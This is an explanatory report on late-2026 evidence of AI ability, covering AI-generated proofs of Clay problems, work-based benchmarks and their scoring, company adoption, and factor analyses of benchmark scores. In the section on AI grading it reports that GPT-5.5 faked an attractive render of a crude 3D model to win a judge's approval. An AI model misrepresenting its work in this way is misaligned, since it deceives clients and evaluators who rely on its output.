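On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the fluid equations can break down too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Clay problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Up to 10,000 copies of the model ran at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

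Clay's rules accept a proof of any one of four statements. Under two of them, a fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Under the other two, the motion can break down when an outside force does act. OpenAI claims to have proved the latter two. Such a proof qualifies as a solution under the rules, but it doesn't settle whether the motion always stays smooth without an outside force.

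Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the AI's 166-page proof is correct but have learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

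There is also a dispute over how much of the work was OpenAI's. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but concedes that it may have trained its models on records of the pair's sessions, with identifying details removed. This doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but if the pair's drafts helped train the model, its success is weaker evidence that it can find such ideas by itself.

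Mathematicians had raised the issue of credit before. In June an international group published the Leiden Declaration, which lists missing attribution among the risks of AI in mathematics, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that in August some experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over ten earlier results.

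### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, even approximately.

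These results took far less effort than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI says almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but other reports credit outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate may be higher, because nobody could have checked all the others in a day.

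About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians disagree about how good the rest of the work is. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said a new era had begun. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.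 The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October manuscripts dealt with the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Clay problem. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a known formula estimates how many there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the error in this estimate depends on where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The error would then grow only about as fast as the square root of x.

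The October manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. For x = 10⁸⁰, this would limit the error to roughly 10⁷⁰, compared with roughly 10⁴⁰ under the full hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who proved even the weaker result would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps.

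The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his code without errors. Several checking programs, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean itself is unlikely to explain why it passed.

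Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This check matters because a dishonest or careless author could add the conclusion as an extra axiom.

The full hypothesis implies that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the November proof confirms the October manuscript's conclusion, but not the argument OpenAI's model gave for it.

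On the same day as the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming that a fluid can develop infinite speed even with no outside force. That would settle the case OpenAI's proof left open. But according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the argument depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and outsiders had not checked it.

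| Announced result | Formal check | Acceptance by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof published by OpenAI | Specialists believe it, but find it hard to read |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Undecided for most; three withdrawn |
| Riemann hypothesis | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Widely believed, but not yet understood |
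| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete | Too early to say |

Clay has not awarded a prize for any of these. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

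The delay has little to do with doubts about the proof. Maynard was 98% or 99% confident in it. But mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true and mainly wanted to know why. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release, arguing that proving a theorem and understanding it are now clearly different things, and that work on understanding this one can begin.

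### Why the sceptics of 2025 were right and then out of date

The published papers proved that people who doubted OpenAI's October 2025 announcement were right. But the episode was weak evidence for the broader view that language models can only repeat what people have already written. It showed that GPT-5 had looked up those ten answers, not whether it or a later model could find new ones. The unit distance result contradicted the broader view within eight months.

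Bloom's objection is still worth raising about any new announcement, because it is clear what would answer it: a correct solution that nobody had published before. Lean can now verify that a solution is correct, often within days, but checking that it is new still takes someone who knows the literature.

In late 2026, mathematicians instead complain mainly about unchecked manuscripts, missing credit and proofs that teach them little. These are good reasons to be careful with the October manuscripts and to distrust the way companies announce results. But they don't show that AI can't do original mathematics, and anyone who still believes it can't needs to explain the proofs that have passed the checks.

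It is harder to say how reliably AI can do it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of question are still too hard for the model, and later test whether a new model does better on them.

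## Professional exams, office work and whole jobs

A proof is either valid or not, but legal, medical and office work is harder to judge because it involves finding out what a client needs, gathering the facts and producing something another person can use. AI models have passed professional exams since 2023. On tests that imitate the work itself, the best published scores of 2026 range from 3% to 85%, depending on how the test is built.

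### The bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Many American states use the exam to license lawyers. Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the test, reports in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored at the 10th percentile.

The bar exam is marked out of 400. GPT-4 got 298, with 158 out of 200 for multiple choice and 140 out of 200 for essays. The examiners don't publish percentiles, so people have to estimate them. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that a score near 298 reaches the 90th percentile on charts from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 was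 about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median.

Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against more suitable groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is the fairest comparison with practising lawyers, and it puts GPT-4 slightly below the middle. Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among people who passed. The last two rows are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubts the essay score because of how the essays were graded.

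OpenAI's other results already gave reason to be suspicious of the bar exam result. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the bar exam percentile rose by 80 points, while the percentile on the law school admission test rose by 40. Essays make up half of the bar exam, yet the percentile on the writing part of a graduate admission test didn't rise at all.

A better percentile still wouldn't show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Martínez points out that the exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. A model trained on a huge collection of text is also, in effect, taking the exam with the books open, while people sit it without them.

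### Medical questions from the public

A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford compared chatbots' medical knowledge with how much they help people. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to name a possible cause and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to going to hospital. Some participants had help from a language model, while others could search the web (The Decoder, *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*).

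The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. When given the scenarios directly, without a patient involved, they identified the condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in 56.3%, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

People who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 45%, no better than the people without a model.

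A member of the public who asks a model for medical advice has to decide which symptoms to mention, and then recognise the right suggestion in the reply. Someone who mentions a headache but not how suddenly it started may get sensible advice for a different illness. Exams given to the model alone don't reveal this problem, because the experts who write the questions include all the relevant facts.

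All three models date from 2024. Newer ones might be better at asking for missing details, but only another trial with the public could show whether that helps. Trials with doctors can't show this. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), for example, 101 practising doctors each wrote assessments of six cases in a randomised study of AI assistance. Doctors know which details matter and can often spot bad advice, so a tool that helped them might still not help patients who used it themselves.

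### Five tests of paid work

Since late 2025 several organisations have built tests from the work people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. In one, the model acts as an account manager and prepares a quote for medical equipment from a price list. Experts in the field then compare the model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons. This is the latest figure the company has published, as *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newer model, gives no GDPval score.

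The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects, worth more than $140,000 in all. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

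Some of that rise came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for competing models, because it costs more to run. Nobody has published results for the 2025 models under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

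AA-Briefcase, a test built by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks based on four fictional office projects, each lasting several weeks. An AI has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations, using facts scattered across nearly 2,000 files, some of which contradict each other. The files include exports with thousands of emails and chat messages. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best model in June, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

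Newer models have since taken the lead. In the early December 2026 ranking of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with a rating of 1811, and Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1653. These ratings compare the models with each other and don't measure how many tasks the leaders now complete in full.

Agents' Last Exam, which the University of California, Berkeley, made with help from more than 300 industry experts, tests AI agents on tasks from more than 50 industries. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, told an interviewer that they wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. GPT-5.5 came first with 24%, and Fable 5 got 22%, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026). Only a perfect score counted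 as a pass. The average on the hardest tasks was 2.6%, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives it 59.3% on this test, but that score probably isn't comparable with the 24% figure. The announcement's table also gives Fable 5 48.7%, more than double its 22% in the Berkeley results. Fable 5 is the same model in both, so the gap probably comes from differences in scoring or test conditions. Within OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5 by about 11 points.

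The research firm SemiAnalysis released the newest of the five tests, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. According to the business site Under30CEO, the best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

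| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A task with all the necessary information | Experts judge it as good as a professional's work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Judges rate it as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase | A task and a large, messy archive | Every requirement met | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
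| Agents' Last Exam | A task from one of over 50 industries | A perfect score | 24% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) |
| GDPx | A long task in a simulated workplace | The task passed, averaged over three attempts | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

Differences in task length explain little of the variation in scores. Brand and Burnham compared three tests in February 2026. On one of them, GDPval, tasks took professionals seven hours on average, and the best model scored 74%. On another, APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, tasks took only two hours, yet the best score was 30%.

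Models also did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken freelancers longer, and if anything did slightly better. They couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, which is true of programming but apparently not of this mixture of freelance work.

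The information supplied with a task matters more. A GDPval task comes with exactly the information the model needs, while APEX-Agents adds files about unrelated clients and projects, so the model has to work out what is relevant. The extra files can't explain the whole difference between the two, because the APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI. AA-Briefcase allows a cleaner comparison, since its requirements differ in how many files a model has to read. Strong models met about 55% of the requirements that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

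Strict scoring also lowers the numbers, because small error rates add up, as in the ten-step problems described earlier. If a model meets each of a task's 20 requirements 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it meets all 20 with a probability of

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

With partial credit, the model scores 95%. If only perfect work counts, it scores 36%.

Mistakes in real work often aren't independent, because one misread spreadsheet can spoil several answers. A model that meets 95% of requirements could complete 95% of tasks perfectly, if all its mistakes fell in one task out of 20, or none, if it made one mistake in every task. We can therefore infer very little from the 95% figure about how much of the model's work an employer could use without checking.

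The right scoring method depends on the job. A contract with one wrong clause may be worse than no contract, while a market report with one missing chart is nearly finished. Most professionals might not get a perfect score either. Artificial Analysis's launch article gives no human result for AA-Briefcase, so its 3% can't be compared with the 84.9% on GDPval, where the standard is a person's work.

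Human grading is another source of error. Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a selected set of GDPval tasks. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and two possible verdicts. If two judges make independent mistakes equally often, 71% agreement means that each is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better than the professional's would win only about 82% of comparisons. GDPval also allows ties, so the highest score a model could expect is different, but a gap of a few points between scores in the 80s may mean very little.

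Using AI to grade the work makes grading cheaper but can inflate the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges can't reliably operate 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

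Each test also covers work chosen to suit its purpose. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of projects with visual or audio output, because judges have to assess the result. Models are weaker with images and sound than with text. GDPx covers fields where SemiAnalysis expects powerful AI to earn money first. None of the five scores is an estimate of the share of all paid work that AI can do.

### Sudden scores and gradual improvement

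All-or-nothing scores can jump even when ability rises steadily, so tests that give credit for partial success are better for telling whether AI is improving gradually or in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers. The output covered over 6,000 tasks drawn from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. They found that AI had mostly improved continuously across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. They included only written tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding doesn't cover work that involves meetings or handling objects.

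Newer models don't improve at everything. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, which rates models by comparing their outputs with each other. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, so on the usual scale for such ratings it would win about 44% of their direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early. If so, different instructions could recover some of the loss. On another test, which uses questions about long professional documents, Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.

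Even perfect scores on all these tests wouldn't show that AI could take over a job. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the model gets one request and gives one answer. An employee asks what the boss meant, learns halfway through that the budget has changed, and knows what the client dislikes. Brand and Burnham expect a model that did very well on these tests to change office jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning and checking it. Radiologists are an earlier example, since their work also turned out to involve much more than reading scans.

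### What companies report

If AI already did a large share of office work well, some of the benefit should appear in company accounts. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%.

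The flat 37% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts companies and ignores how much each one gained. A company that gained $1 million from AI last year and $50 million this year counts once both times. Competition may also pass the benefit to customers. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return in half the time, prices may fall until none of them earns more than before. But companies that have paid for AI have a reason to say it worked, and most still report no effect on earnings.

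The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is quick growth, but almost four in five still do not use it. The figure also does not measure how much firms use AI, so one that drafts a single advertisement a month with it counts the same as one that has reorganised its whole business around it.

Individuals have taken up AI much faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from these tools beyond what they paid for them. Little of that would show up in company earnings, because it includes benefits such as using a free chatbot to plan a holiday.

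### Capability and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who listed the errors in other sciences' use of machine learning, explain why AI's economic effects are slow. They distinguish between what AI methods can do, the products people build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Capabilities can improve within months, but adoption takes much longer because companies have to redesign jobs, train staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factories gained little when they swapped a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around many small motors.

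This argument is often used to play down AI, but it also gives believers in rapid progress a reply to the McKinsey figures. If adoption always lags behind a real advance, flat earnings in 2026 don't disprove the advance, because they reflect decisions companies made a year or two earlier with weaker models. A company that tried an AI agent in 2025 and gave up on it has learned little about the models of late 2026.

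The reply is partly right, but people could use it to excuse any disappointing result for decades. Tests of the models themselves help because they don't depend on how quickly companies change. If models did nearly all office work well and companies were just slow to use them, the best model should score far above 12% on GDPx. The models still aren't good enough, at least for long tasks with messy files, so slow adoption can't be the only reason for the flat earnings.

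The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, earnings should rise over the next few years as companies reorganise, even if they keep using today's models. If the models' mistakes are the main obstacle, earnings should stay flat until scores on tests like GDPx rise. Companies keep replacing their models, so nobody will be able to test the first forecast directly. But economists could compare companies that started using the same model at different times. If the early starters gain much more from it, reorganisation matters. If they gain no more than the latecomers, the model itself is probably holding them back.

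## Do abilities rise together?

Between 2023 and 2026 the leading models improved faster at programming, mathematics and puzzles than at office work. One general ability may improve with each new model and raise every score, or developers may have worked on many separate abilities at the same time. Several studies confirm that benchmark scores rise together, but the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

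### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method for estimating how many separate dimensions lie behind a set of test scores. Suppose five models take three tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Reading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 25 |

Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The correlation is 0.86 between mathematics and programming, 0.76 between mathematics and images, and 0.84 between programming and images.

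A researcher can check whether one hidden quantity, the general factor, would produce these correlations. She rescales the tests to the same average and spread, then treats each score as

score = loading × general factor + remainder

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on the factor. The remainder is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The loadings here are 0.88 for mathematics, 0.97 for programming and 0.86 for images, and 0.88 × 0.86 reproduces the correlation of 0.76 between mathematics and images. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which averages 82% across the three tests.

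With only three tests, one factor nearly always fits. With twelve tests, a single factor has to explain 66 correlations using only 12 loadings, so it may not fit. When it doesn't, researchers add a second or third factor.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people have a general factor of mental ability, after noticing that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores.

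A strong general factor means that the models that lead on one test tend to lead on the others, even if all of them do badly on some tests. No model in the table scores above 25% on the image test, yet that test has a loading of 0.86, because the models that score higher on it also score higher on programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a similar idea to track progress over periods when single benchmarks saturate. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

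Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D together. In simplified form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

where s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose s is 0.1 for two tests. On the easier test an old model scores 50% and a newer one 90%, which puts the newer one 22 points ahead on the index. On the harder test that newer model scores only 10%, while the latest model scores 50%, another 22 points ahead. The latest model is therefore 44 points above the old one, although the two never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way.

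The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best score among non-reasoning models. In the example above, 14 points would take a model from 50% to 80% on the same test.

The index is too imprecise to rank the top models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July, scored 161.6 and 161.1.

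Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's index score predicts its results on individual benchmarks very well. This is better evidence that there is one ability to measure than the mere existence of an index, because anyone can combine unrelated numbers into an index.

### Larger models and newer models

Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) covers 591 models, the most of any of these studies, and twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor general achievement rather than general intelligence, because the tests drew mostly on acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

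The factor also had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of weights in a model, which complicates reading it as an ability. Language models vary in size far more than human brains do, and some have a thousand times as many weights as others. A bigger model usually does better on every test, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size. He used results from a public leaderboard, where an ordinary factor analysis gives one factor with 72% of the variation that the tests share. He then kept only the difference between each model's actual score and the score expected for its size. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. At those correlations, two tests share 41% and 23% of their variation, respectively. So size explains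 a good part of the pattern on that leaderboard, but models that are unusually good for their size on one test still tend to be so on others.

Companies no longer publish the size of most frontier models, but they do publish release dates, and newer models tend to do better at everything too. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 with scores on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed the steady improvement over time, that dimension still accounted for 77%.

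Krakauer's title refers to a different result, a fall in the first dimension's share on four of the tests. The share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised.

However, the later group contains only four models, which is far too few. With a group that small, even four unrelated tests would give a first dimension of roughly 60% by chance. When Krakauer instead added the new models to the old ones, the figure stayed above 90%. He acknowledges that the small group can't confirm a second factor.

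He also reports that after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the general factor here is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five differences must then add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation near −0.25 whatever the tests measure. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

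### How many factors there are

The number of factors depends on the rule for counting them. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and a later study with a less strict rule found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

The answer also depends on which tests researchers include. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions. Six of its 16 benchmarks covered reasoning and ten covered safety, such as whether a model refuses to write a phishing email. The analysis found two dimensions, reasoning and safety, although the program was not given the benchmarks' categories. A study with only reasoning tests could not have found the safety dimension. One supposed safety test, about social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and almost none with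 the safety dimension. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether tests of paid work measure anything that academic tests miss. The data come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model under the same conditions. They cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, where the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, two tests of agents that use tools in multi-step work, and a set of command-line tasks. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and the thresholds for accepting them before looking at any results.

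All twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79. In an analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Zhu had predicted that removing the effect of date would lower the 74.5% by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, and Zhu reports this as a failed prediction. The confidence interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since later models are in fact better.

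The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen for counting factors. This seems to suggest a buyer could ignore them and look at a single overall score.

The other half of the study complicates this. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared with the two linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but the simple average did better with two methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better than one average did, so the gain isn't specific to economic tests.

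The two results are compatible because the first test is much harder to pass. Under its counting rule, a second factor counts only if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce, and with 96 configurations a modest second factor would fail. The first result therefore doesn't show that models have only one ability. For most purposes, one score captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month has more reason to look at the separate columns, because those models don't differ in age.

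### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension dominates. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities that developers improve separately, and developers pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

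Both can produce exactly the same scores. Suppose a company releases four models:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 45 |
| Third | 60 | 60 |
| Fourth | 80 | 75 |

In a deep world, the models have 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of general ability, and each unit adds 20 points in mathematics and 15 in programming. In a contingent world, the company has a separate team for each subject. Each year the mathematics team adds 20 points to the mathematics score only, and the programming team adds 15 points to the programming score only. The correlation between the scores is 1 in both worlds, so no factor analysis of this table could show which world produced it.

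An experiment could distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Suppose the company closes the programming team and the mathematics team raises its score to 100 as planned. In the deep world, the mathematics team can do this only by adding a fifth unit of general ability, which also raises the programming score to 90. In the contingent world, the programming score stays at 75.

AI systems have sometimes gained one ability alone and sometimes many together. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text, beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

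### Evidence that could separate them

In Epoch AI's more varied collection of benchmark scores, the general dimension accounted for only about half the variation. Epoch AI also looked for a second dimension. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and relatively bad at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI called the dimension "Claudiness".

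Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code. If there were only one ability to improve, that work should have made its models just as strong at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The dimension was barely distinguishable from chance, and the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

Companies' spending also suggests that training in one field doesn't reliably improve performance in others. They invest heavily in practice environments for particular industries, in which a model attempts a task and software scores the result. They would have less reason to pay for these if they expected training in mathematics to improve everything else. But even if skills carried over well, a company might still buy these environments to gain a small advantage in a valuable market.

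Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task they have never practised, to see whether the general dimension predicts their scores. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models have practised. The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch seem to support the contingent view, though the harness partly caused them. People also hear more about new tests that the best models fail than about those they pass easily, which makes transfer look rarer than it is.

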